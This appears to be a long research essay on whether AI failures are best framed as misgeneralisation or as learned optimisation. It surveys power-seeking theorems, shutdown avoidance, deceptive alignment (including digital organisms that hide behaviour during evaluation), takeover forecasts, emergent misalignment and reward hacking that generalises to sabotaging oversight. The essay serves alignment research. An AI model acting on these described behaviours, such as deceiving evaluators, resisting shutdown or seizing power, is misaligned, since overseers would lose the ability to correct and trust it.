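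### Predicting a preference from its history

We can use the 2022 definitions to identify when a goal has misgeneralised, but not to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the learned goal from an agent's training. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing one pair in each maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

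Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score and supposed that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often 89.73% of the time for pairs left out of the fitting. Both the scores and R_π come from behaviour, but only the scores can be wrong about behaviour that wasn't used to fit them.

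Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse when their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, so neither result can be assumed to hold for other agents and objects. The agents also kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have.

To explain this, Brown and Young model each agent with ten hidden values, one for each colour or shape. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises these until the object's total is high enough. Suppose that every feature learns at the same rate and that training stops when the total reaches 4:

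1. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each.
2. The agent then trains on a red ring. "Red" already supplies 2, so the model adds 1 to "red" and 1 to "ring".
3. The final values are 3 for "red", 2 for "cross" and 1 for "ring". A red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring 4.

By the formula above, this agent would choose the red cross over the red ring about 73% of the time, even though it had trained on the ring more recently. If it had trained only on the ring, "ring" would have reached 2. Because the agent already favoured red, it learned less about the ring.

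In the full model, features learn at different rates and can be confused with one another. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Still, their results are good evidence that one can predict some misgeneralised goals without finding a search process, or even looking inside the network.

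Language models can also learn positional proxies. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correct answer to every training question was option A. The training data contained no factual or logical errors, but the models learned to choose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data they had never trained on. Further training without the bias reversed the shift, but unevenly.

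## What is lost and gained by dropping the optimiser?

Brown and Young could predict which of two objects an agent would choose without claiming that it searched for anything. But their scores only rank objects, so we can't use them to predict what the agent would do if someone built a wall in front of its favourite. If we knew that the agent compares routes by whether they end at a red cross, we would expect it to look for another way round. Losing predictions like this one is a real loss, because most worries about misaligned AI concern situations nobody has tested yet.

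### What we can no longer predict

A system that searches picks the highest-scoring plan it considers. If people block that plan, it picks the next best by the same objective. This is known as the nearest unblocked strategy problem. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* mentions it as a worry about AIs that have some long-term goals but also care about other things, such as not lying. Such an AI might find a way to go rogue without lying. A system that relies on heuristics instead of search fails when its heuristic is blocked, unless training has also produced a heuristic for getting round the obstacle.

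Search is also a reason to expect extreme actions. The cleaning robot in the 2019 paper scatters dust so that it can sweep it up again, because that plan scores well. It can find this plan by search even if it was never rewarded for scattering dust, whereas a robot that follows the rule "sweep where there is dust" would not scatter any.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals, such as getting money or not being switched off, are useful for almost any final goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a formal version. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and analyses which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, or stay on and end up in any one of three rooms. If we assign rewards to these four endings at random, the best ending is a room three times out of four, so staying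 on is optimal for 75% of reward functions. The paper's theorem relies on symmetries of roughly this kind, which occur in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed. The theorem applies to optimal policies, and the paper leaves learned policies to later work.

The fourth prediction is that a model may behave well only while it is in training. An earlier version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how this could happen to a policy with broad, misaligned goals:

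1. The policy predicts that its supervisors would penalise it for acting on those goals, so it does what they want.
2. It therefore gets high reward, and training reinforces the goals that led it to behave this way.
3. After release, it notices that its situation has changed and seeks power more directly.

The first step requires a policy that predicts consequences and has a goal that extends beyond the current task. If we know only that a model's behaviour may generalise badly, we have no particular reason to expect this sequence.

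Still, a system doesn't need to plan in order to behave well only during tests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites digital organisms, small programs that evolve inside a computer. They evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop their unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. A simple rule was enough for this, because selection could favour organisms that had the rule. A planner could in principle do the same the first time it mattered, without having been selected for it.

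Power-seeking doesn't need an optimiser either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the reward used in training, can redirect it to different outcomes. In the example with three rooms, each setting that leads to being switched off has counterparts that lead to the rooms, so most settings lead to staying on. Turner and Tadepalli consider procedures ranging from optimal to random and find that many are retargetable.

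Someone who gives up the optimiser framing can therefore keep only a rather weak version of instrumental convergence. It concerns most settings of a parameter, but developers don't choose settings at random, so we would still need to know something about the setting they chose or the agent it produced.

### Something to find and edit

Hubinger hoped that if the models he worried about do search, people could separate them into pieces, by design or with interpretability tools. They could then inspect the objective by itself, or replace it and keep the rest. Similarly, Mikulik called it "too limiting" to speak only of malign generalisation because he wanted a theory of agents to suggest concrete ways of aligning them. We can get new tests and more training data from a description of behaviour, but not a part of the network to look for.

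Researchers have had some success finding such parts. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a maze agent and four kinds of object. In certain channels, the activations followed almost the same course for all four, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another. They differed mainly in size. Adding a constant to the activations completely redirected the agent.

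This is the kind of repair Hubinger had in mind, but it didn't depend on finding a search. The same is true of the cheese channels Mini and colleagues found. To look for something like this, we have to assume that the network represents what it is heading for, which is weaker than assuming that it compares plans.

Speaking only of misgeneralisation also puts very different failures in the same category. Gopher's needless question about what 6 is counts as goal misgeneralisation, and so would an AI's attempt to take over the company that built it. In a discussion of what "inner alignment" should mean, one commenter said that generalisation errors without learned optimisers didn't seem to be a huge problem, whereas a powerful optimiser with slightly wrong goals could end the world. The commenter wanted to keep the term's narrow meaning so that people could check whether a proposed solution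 addressed the problem of such optimisers.

The other person in the discussion doubted there was a clear difference. They argued that any AI that does a task well is in some sense optimising for it, and that an AI that pursues the right goal badly could be as dangerous as one with the wrong goal. The first commenter answered that remembering which actions worked in similar situations is different from predicting the consequences of each action and ranking them.

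I think the first commenter is right that these are different mechanisms, and that the second makes a single system much harder to contain. But errors without optimisers could still do great damage through a cascade of failures like the one Christiano described.

### Looking for an objective that isn't there

The optimiser framing has its own costs, and one of them is wasted effort. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a project that began as an attempt to find examples of mesa-optimisers. The researcher trained a network on 9-by-9 mazes, gave it a 33-by-33 one, and plotted its output after every step of computation. The mazes had no loops, so there was only one path between any two squares. The network had learned to work like this:

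1. Find a square that has only one way out and is neither the start nor the goal.
2. Fill it in, since the path can't go through it.
3. Repeat until only the path is left.

This procedure never proposes or scores a route. Other researchers later compared a recurrent maze network with dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes, and the two agreed on 98.8% of them. Anyone who kept looking for the network's objective would have been looking for something it didn't need. In this case the plots were enough to settle the question fairly quickly, and the project led to the work on the Sokoban network, which does choose between routes. So the search for mesa-optimisers was worthwhile, as long as researchers were prepared to find something else.

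Soares expects the same difficulty with much more capable systems, even though he thinks they will be dangerous. He predicts that the first artificial minds will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", without a separate goal that the rest of the system serves. As such a mind became much more capable, it would sort out its internal conflicts and start to pursue something more consistently, but by then it wouldn't let anyone edit its goal. If he is right, a tool for reading a model's objective would show nothing clear while people could still use it.

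People who assume that a system has an objective may also overestimate how consistent it is. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, suggests that an agent's goals may be coherent only in some normal range of situations. He compares this to students who share nearly all their beliefs but disagree strongly about strange thought experiments in a philosophy class. Their answers might have been different if they had watched a different film the night before. He thinks some advanced AI systems may be like this, and could act unpredictably but very competently in situations unlike their training.

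He also describes how a system might come to seek resources without reasoning about what they are for. At first, a model gathers information or money because it has worked out that this will help with its task. Working this out every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so further training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. The resulting model would accumulate resources by default, and it could be dangerous without fitting the 2019 definition, at least in this part of its behaviour. This is speculation about future training, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model without internal search will not seek power.

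### Is the reward an objective?

Alex Turner, who also worked on the papers about optimal and retargetable agents, objects to an assumption that comes earlier in the argument. Hubinger and colleagues call the score used in training the "base objective". In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner makes two claims against thinking of reward in this way:

- Deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake as their main goal.
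- A reward function is not a kind of utility function. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are, whereas a reward changes the network.

Suppose a developer rewards a robot for picking up rubbish. Turner would say that the reward strengthens whatever the network was doing to recognise rubbish, go to it and put it away, rather than giving the robot a measure of how good that outcome is. In his metaphor, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the agent.

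Turner doesn't expect training to produce an agent that maximises the reward function its developers wrote, so he sees little use in searching for a function that would be safe to maximise. He thinks developers should instead ask which computations each reward will strengthen. He also rejects the division between outer and inner alignment. He recognises only the problem of how to grow good cognition inside the agent, and he argued in a later post on the subject that the division turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones.

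One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that they had understood this all along. Their account of deception depends on it, because a deceptive model survives training only if training reinforces the computations already producing its good behaviour. In the co-author's view, calling the reward an "objective" was only a choice of words. Turner thought the wording had misled people, and that the paper mostly discussed what training selects for rather than which computations it reinforces. He later reread *Utility ≠ Reward* and was pleasantly surprised by how well it handled the point.

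*when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to how far Turner's first claim extends. The writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an algorithm that learns to predict reward and then plans with its predictions. Turner accepts that planning agents with a hard-coded goal are exceptions, but he doesn't expect anyone to build general AI that way.

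Turner's account of how reward works is accurate for the standard set-up that Mikulik described. It undermines any argument that infers a model's goal from the reward used to train it. It does not rule out mesa-optimisers, because the computations that reward strengthens could include a search.

He himself sees trained agents as closer to coalitions of heuristics whose influence depends on the situation. He finds some support for this in the network that headed for either the cheese or the corner. We could still describe that network as maximising a single, sufficiently elaborate utility function. For example, the agent might value being near the corner, value sharing a square with the cheese, care less about later rewards, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. The researchers who studied the network thought this sort of model deserved a fair test but doubted that its predictions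 would be accurate in detail.

### Probable and predictive

In 2023 Shah raised a more general problem. Both pessimists and optimists about AI argue from the objectives that future systems will have to what those systems will do. He thought that these arguments need a notion of "objective" with two properties:

- Probable: we have a good argument that the systems we build will have an objective in this sense.
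- Predictive: if we know that a system has such an objective, and we know how it behaved on limited training data, we can predict important things about its behaviour in new situations.

He used "new situations" to mean situations as unfamiliar as those in which an AI carries out a plan that leads to catastrophe. He limited the argument to deep learning because he was fairly confident that some theoretical agents, such as the idealised planner AIXI, would pursue power. He then tried several notions of "objective".

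| What we count as the objective | Probable? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| The measure that a distinct internal mechanism uses to evaluate outcomes | No | Yes |
| The goal of some internal process that loosely resembles optimisation | Yes | No |
| Any function that the system's behaviour maximises in all situations | Yes | No |
| A simple function that its behaviour maximises in all situations | No | Yes |
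| A function that its behaviour in training maximises | Yes | No |

The reward function fails for a reason Turner would accept. Agents trained on a reward usually stop acting competently in new situations, though a few have competently pursued something other than that reward. Shah left it open whether future systems would behave differently.

The second row is the 2019 definition read strictly. If a model had a mechanism that scores outcomes, and we knew the measure it used, we could predict a lot. But Shah knew of no good argument that large networks will contain such a mechanism. If we relax the definition until it probably applies, we can no longer derive much from it.

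The last three rows define the objective by behaviour. If any function counts, we can always use the trivial objective R_π, which gives us no predictions. If the function has to be simple, we can't be sure that one will fit. If it only has to fit the training data, too many functions qualify, such as both "get the coin" and "move right".

Assuming that training favours simple networks may not be enough to choose among these candidates, because several quite different networks may all be simple. Shah gave this reply, using the example of an agent that knows a lot about the world and is fine-tuned to solve mazes without loops. It could solve every such maze by following one wall, filling in dead ends or searching for the exit. We can't tell what this agent would do outside a maze just by assuming that training produces the simplest network.

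Shah also considered arguments that predict generalisation without mentioning objectives, and found most of them plausible but not convincing:

- An AI that could design advanced nanotechnology must be planning coherently, so it will seek resources whatever its goal is. Shah was not confident in this, nor in the related claim that general-purpose search is so useful that AI systems will rely on it.
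- Training selects strongly for low loss, so it will produce a model that cares directly about low loss. Shah could believe this of perfect training, but the first superhuman systems will be nowhere near that limit.
- A capable AI must have clear concepts that work in new situations. But an AI with a clear concept of manipulation could use it either to protect people from propaganda or to persuade them to give it more freedom.
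- AIs trained on short tasks will care only about short tasks. But people choose short tasks for their long-term results, as with a chief executive's daily work, so an AI might come to care about those results directly.

He concluded that the arguments are good enough to justify work on alignment but don't show that we are doomed without it. He preferred to say that an AI has tended to do X in training and that, for a stated reason, he expects it to do Z in situation Y.

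Shah's recommended wording is useful, but we still have to supply the reason. One possible reason is "because it compares plans by where they lead", which would be a good one if we had checked it. His table also describes what we had grounds in 2023 to expect of future systems, not what any particular network contains. The Sokoban network comes fairly close to the second row, since researchers could read the quantities that select its route well enough to change its choice. So an objective can help us predict a network's behaviour once we have found it, but we may not find one in the next network we examine.

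### Humans and octopuses

Kokotajlo replied that the same argument would apply to people. We have no exact notion of a human objective either, but talking about what people want often helps us predict what they will do, so it would be absurd to stop. He took this as some evidence that the same method will work for advanced AI, since both humans and advanced AI are very large neural networks that learn many tasks in many environments. Another commenter doubted that "massive neural net" was a useful category, because understanding one kind of network often does little to help us understand another.

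Shah answered that taking human objectives too literally leads to bad predictions. We might conclude that each person will seek power and try to wipe out everyone else in pursuit of their own objective, or that people who grow up in similar environments will share an objective and never conflict. When we say that Alice is trying to advance her career, everybody understands that she also cares about other things. We know this from long experience of other people and from introspection, and we have neither kind of evidence for AI.

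Kokotajlo then asked whether Shah would really refuse to speculate about the goals of less familiar creatures, such as aliens that landed yesterday or octopuses that a cult had spent a century breeding for intelligence. Shah said that he would, though he noted that people could gather plenty of evidence about the octopuses, as they probably will about AI. If he knew only that the creatures had done X so far, he might predict that they would keep doing X. This resembles saying that X is their goal, but he would be much less confident in the prediction than Kokotajlo would be.

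Kokotajlo also imagined copying one mind a billion times, running the copies at a thousand times human speed and letting them do most of the world's work. His gut feeling was that there was a 90% chance the copies would seize power if the original was a random modern American, and a 98% chance if it was an intelligent octopus or an artificial network. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 15% for the American, 75% for the octopus and 95% for the network. He was thinking of how powerful groups have treated weaker ones throughout history, including how people treat animals.

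Someone answered by reversing the roles, arguing that if you were the mind running an octopus planet, you could leave the octopuses alone while giving up almost nothing, and you probably would. Shah agreed that an enslaved person would take a chance to escape by seizing power, but he didn't think we could learn much about AI from this.

Kokotajlo is right that a rough idea of a goal can be useful, and Shah's test may be too strict for everyday predictions. But they were arguing about whether an AI would try to take over, and our experience with people helps least with that question. When we say that a person "wants" something, we rely on what we know of human nature to fill in what the word leaves out. For a new kind of mind, we would have to learn those details separately.

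The case for serious risk doesn't have to depend on objectives. Another commenter argued that very powerful systems will reshape the world, and that people won't be able to steer them if the usual process of building systems, finding their faults and fixing them breaks down. Shah had left this argument aside because it doesn't concern how AI systems generalise.

### Can we predict power-seeking without knowing the goal?

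*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) replies directly to Shah's challenge. It assumes that an agent learns some goal that fits its training rewards, without specifying which, and examines whether the agent would avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Its proof swaps the reward of being shut down, which the agent can receive only once, with that of a state it can return to again and again. For illustration, suppose an agent counts each later step for 10% less than the one before, so γ = 0.9. A reward of r at every step is then worth

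$$r+\gamma r+\gamma^2 r+\dots=\frac{r}{1-\gamma}=10r$$

1. One possible goal gives 10 for shutdown and 0.5 for every step spent in a certain room. Staying in the room is worth 5 in total, so the agent accepts shutdown.
2. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth 0.5 and the room is worth 100, so the agent avoids shutdown.
3. The swap doesn't always work in the other direction. A goal that gives 1 for shutdown and 2 per step in the room favours the room by 20 to 1. After a swap it still favours the room, by 10 to 2.

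Every goal that accepts shutdown therefore has a counterpart that avoids it, while many goals that avoid shutdown have counterparts that also avoid it. If neither state came up in training, the swap doesn't change any training reward, so training can't favour one goal over its counterpart.

Turner objected that agents don't acquire goals at random from all those compatible with training. In the maze with cheese in the corner, one compatible goal could be to reach the bottom left square of any new maze. Most compatible goals wouldn't lead the agent to the cheese or to the top right corner, the two places it tends to go. Turner had predicted roughly this behaviour by asking what had accompanied reward in training.

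The paper's defence was that we don't need to know which goal an agent has to predict that it will tend to seek power. Turner accepted that this follows from the assumptions but still thought them improbable. In Shah's terms, the paper makes a good case that power-seeking is predictive and a weaker one that it is probable.

Instrumental convergence may also be less predictive than it sounds. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in it, but points out that in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer. If one option would bring more money and another more allies, we can't infer from "it will seek power" which the agent will choose. It argues that the prediction is more useful when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Those are also the situations in which we are least able to test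 the prediction by experiment.

### Three tests for the lander

Barnett's lander follows three rules that steer it towards red ground. A second, hypothetical lander behaves identically in training but searches. Before each burn, it predicts where various thruster settings would take it and picks the settings most likely to end in a gentle landing on red. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to see what each framing predicts.

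| What changes | Lander with three rules | Lander that searches |
|---|---|---|
| The red ground moves to the other side of the craft | Turns and lands on it | Turns and lands on it |
| A tall wire fence, unlike anything in training, blocks the way | Flies into the fence | Goes over or round it, if its predictions take account of the fence |
| The left thruster gives half the power requested | Tips over to the left | Recovers if it learns about the fault, but may crash if it doesn't |

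Moving the red ground doesn't distinguish a lander that searches from one that follows rules, because the rules respond to wherever the red is now. If the ground kept moving steadily, the lander that searches might aim ahead of it, but only if it could predict the motion.

The broken thruster is a less useful test than it seems, because neither a recovery nor a crash shows whether the lander searches. When the red ground is to the right, the rules set the left thruster to 50% power and the right to 45%, but the left delivers only 25%, so the craft tips left, away from the red. When the red is directly below, the thrusters deliver 17.5% and 35%, and the craft tips left again. None of the rules will correct this. A lander that searches could set the left thruster to 70% to get the usual 35%, but it would first have to learn that the thruster was faulty, and it could crash before then. A lander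 with a simple feedback rule, such as "add power on the side that is dropping", could recover without comparing any alternatives.

The fence separates them best, especially if the only gap is some distance away and reaching it means flying away from the red ground. A rule for approaching red ground will never take the craft away from it. If a lander flies away from the red, goes through the gap and comes back, it has probably taken account of where the longer route leads. One success might come from luck or a rule left over from training, so we would want to repeat the test with different obstacles. A failure would be weaker evidence, because a lander that searches will also hit the fence if it doesn't predict that the fence will block it.

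### Goals without an optimiser

There are two main options between calling a system an optimiser and describing only how it generalises. One is the intentional stance. "It wants to land on red ground" accurately describes both landers, in training and when the ground moves, but it would also lead us to expect both to get past the fence. We ascribed the goal from behaviour in training, so the description has the fault that Shah identified in the last row of his table.

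Shah's own views seem to have shifted. In his discussion with Barnett and Mikulik, he defined objectives by the intentional stance, but by 2023 he was inclined to avoid saying that an AI "has an objective". He was still happy to talk about building AI that is trying to do what we want, because this describes the AI's aim without predicting that it will succeed. He also thought that "trying" ordinarily implies much less than people in AI safety usually mean by "objective". For example, a person can try to win a game of chess without wanting to turn the universe into a computer that solves chess.

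We can use the intentional stance more safely if we state where the description has held up. Saying that an agent "heads for red ground, and nobody has tested it with obstacles" is less impressive than saying that it "wants red ground", but nobody would rely on the first description to predict that the agent would go around an obstacle.

The other option comes from Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, who wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. In their definition, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if:

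1. It represents outcomes, meaning broad features of the world that it could affect.
2. It also represents what it expects each broad course of action to bring about.
3. It relies on these expectations consistently when it decides what to do, and picks actions that should bring about outcomes it favours. The favoured outcomes are its goals.

This is less demanding than the 2019 definition. The network needn't contain a separate objective function, and it can favour a set of outcomes without looking for the best one, so extreme actions don't follow as easily. But it still has to choose actions by their predicted results, which is how a lander would get past the fence. Deceptive alignment also requires this ability, along with the network's knowledge of its own situation. A policy that predicts how its supervisors will respond can take that into account when choosing what to do.

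Barnett's lander fails the second condition because it never predicts anything. The maze network represents where the cheese is, but nobody has shown that it predicts where its moves will lead. The Sokoban network fits the definition best. Leela's network looks ahead, but in thousands of puzzles its last layers override the winning move, so it doesn't clearly meet the "consistently" part of the definition.

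Ngo and his co-authors cite some evidence from other networks. An agent that plays Capture the Flag has neurons that respond when someone takes its flag, and the chess program AlphaZero represents concepts such as king safety. This is good evidence for the first condition, but not for the other two. Ngo and his co-authors say that how far existing policies plan in this way is an important open question. They expect such planning to become more common, because it is a powerful way to do long tasks and developers will build networks that support it.

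The condition that the network uses its representations consistently is the weak point. Kokotajlo distinguishes the goals a system represents from those that best describe its behaviour, and he thinks training could make them diverge. His example is a company with a humanitarian mission. The mission statement never changes, and managers sincerely refer to it. But as the company grows, most of the new staff work on products, publicity or lobbying, and unusual ideas for serving the mission are rarely adopted. Someone who read only the mission statement would not notice this change.

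Something similar could happen in a network if training left the represented goal unchanged but introduced biases elsewhere. Reading the goal would then give people false reassurance, and editing it might have little effect.

Shah said he could imagine an objective between his strict and loose readings that was both probable and predictive, but he didn't know how to define it. Internally represented goals are a reasonable candidate. We have some grounds for expecting them, and if a system has one and uses it consistently, we can predict that it will get round new obstacles. We would have to check each model for this consistency. One way would be to block the model's usual route, as with the fence, then edit the outcome it represents and see whether its detour leads somewhere else.

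## Which framing fits the failures of current language models?

A maze agent has only a few places to go, so we can change the outcome it represents and watch where it ends up. This is harder with a language model, which can write about almost anything and often fails in ways that don't obviously serve any one outcome. In 2025, for example, researchers trained a model to give bad advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

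### From car advice to bank robbery

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

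Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. They fine-tuned copies of the model on one kind of answer at a time and gave every copy the same 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

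Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers on narrow subjects, it became more broadly misaligned. Unlike fine-tuning on thousands of written answers, reinforcement learning gives the model only a numerical reward, with no examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

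Under the optimiser framing, "harm people" is an objective that fits both the training examples and the new answers. But a model searching for ways to harm people should give advice that somebody might follow, and models trained on obviously wrong answers were somewhat prone to giving satirical or absurd answers. The kind of misbehaviour also depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

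The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and then only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on the same amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. A model that was protecting its objective from modification should have been harder to repair, though this experiment gave the model little opportunity to protect its objective.

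We can call the failure misgeneralisation without claiming that the model has an objective, but the label doesn't explain why training on bad car advice should lead the model to suggest bank robbery. The model could just as well have learned to be wrong only about cars, or to be incompetent at everything.

### A character instead of an objective

Language models first learn to predict text by and about a huge variety of real and fictional people, and so learn to imitate many kinds of character. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues (2026) propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) explains the idea, fine-tuning moves a model towards whichever character would best explain the new examples.

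Wang and colleagues had already explained emergent misalignment in much the same way:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model can imitate malicious and sarcastic characters as well as helpful ones.
2. Fine-tuning favours bad advice about cars. Malicious characters are likely to give bad advice, so strengthening them improves the training score.
3. The same characters also have bad things to say about money, power and health, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

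Nothing in this explanation requires the model to compare plans or score outcomes.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into features (2.1 million in this case) that each tend to respond to something fairly specific. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and added each one to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave.

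They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", activates in ordinary text mainly on the words of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others activate on sarcasm, which may explain the absurd answers. After training on wrong answers, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which weakly suggests that a persona was involved there too.

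The toxic persona feature also gave an earlier warning than the model's answers did. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Researchers can therefore make useful predictions by looking inside a model even if they aren't looking for an optimiser.

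*Story Imprinting* tested the persona account by fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant's character, yet the Assistant took on traits from characters who resembled it. For example, if the helpful, friendly characters talked about crows in response to some trigger, the Assistant learned to do the same. A mesa-objective would not naturally explain this result, because training rewarded the model only for predicting the stories.

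Researchers are also trying to map the characters a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), they recorded the activations of models playing different characters and used them to locate the Assistant among the rest. They also asked whether a model behaves oddly because it has drifted into another persona.

Intervening on a persona during training has had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment with low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by restricting how the weights can change. Removing a persona direction from the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model still learned the narrow coding skill. With full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, the same intervention cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

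But the paper also reports a case in which steering a model away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while steering it in a random direction lowered misalignment. Training may have overcompensated for the push away from the persona, but this is a guess. Steering against a direction during training is not necessarily safe, even if that direction controls misalignment in the finished model.

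Fine-tuned models also don't behave badly on every subject, though a single villainous character might be expected to. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's activations on each question before any narrow fine-tuning. This supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something the model already has, though it may be more complicated than one character.

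The persona account doesn't rule out optimisation either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes the Assistant as a stable character with its own values and traits, and notes that the "evil persona" also recurs without explicit prompting. A character with stable values may have goals. To imitate a competent schemer, a model would have to work out what one would do next, which may involve planning. The objective would then belong to the character, and a new prompt or a little fine-tuning might remove it. We can't tell from answers to 44 questions how well the malicious character would plan over a long task.

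### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their usual misalignment test, but on broader tests it was more deceptive, made up more facts and did more to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active than before. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic also reported wider misalignment after reward hacking.

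The optimiser framing is more attractive here than for the bad advice. If the model has come to care about its score, it has a reason to deceive anyone who might catch it cheating and to weaken their oversight. On the persona account, the model has become the kind of character who cheats, and such characters also tend to lie.

These explanations predict different behaviour when lying doesn't help. A model whose only objective is its score should be honest when honesty doesn't lower that score, whereas a dishonest character might lie anyway. The increase in made-up facts slightly favours the persona account, since it isn't obvious how making up facts would improve a score. But a model that has learned to guess when it lacks the information to answer would also make up facts, without a hidden objective or a dishonest character.

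Describing a model as seeking a high score, or as having a dishonest character, gives us a reason to expect it to sabotage oversight. If we say only that reward hacking generalised badly, we have no particular reason to expect this. Developers would also choose different remedies depending on which of the two specific descriptions they accepted. Hiding the score or changing how they calculate it should help with a model that seeks the score, while a dishonest character might need examples of honest behaviour.

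### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Both of these accounts treat bad behaviour as fairly consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent it is by running models on the same task many times. They split the error into a part that comes from the model's average behaviour, called bias, and a part that comes from variation between runs, called variance. For a programming task with T automatic tests and R runs, the split is

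$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(1-y_{r,j})^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(1-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(y_{r,j}-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here y is 1 if the program passes test j in run r and 0 if it fails, and ȳ is the share of runs in which it passes that test. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". For a single test, it works out like this:

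| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With only one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 40% to 90% therefore becomes more incoherent by this measure, although it makes far fewer errors and its results vary less. With several tests, incoherence depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that always passes one test and never passes another has an error of 0.5 and an incoherence of 0%. If it passes each test half the time, the error is still 0.5 but the incoherence is 50%.

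Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the programming problems, longer attempts also had higher error, so the arithmetic that makes better models look more incoherent can't fully explain the result there.

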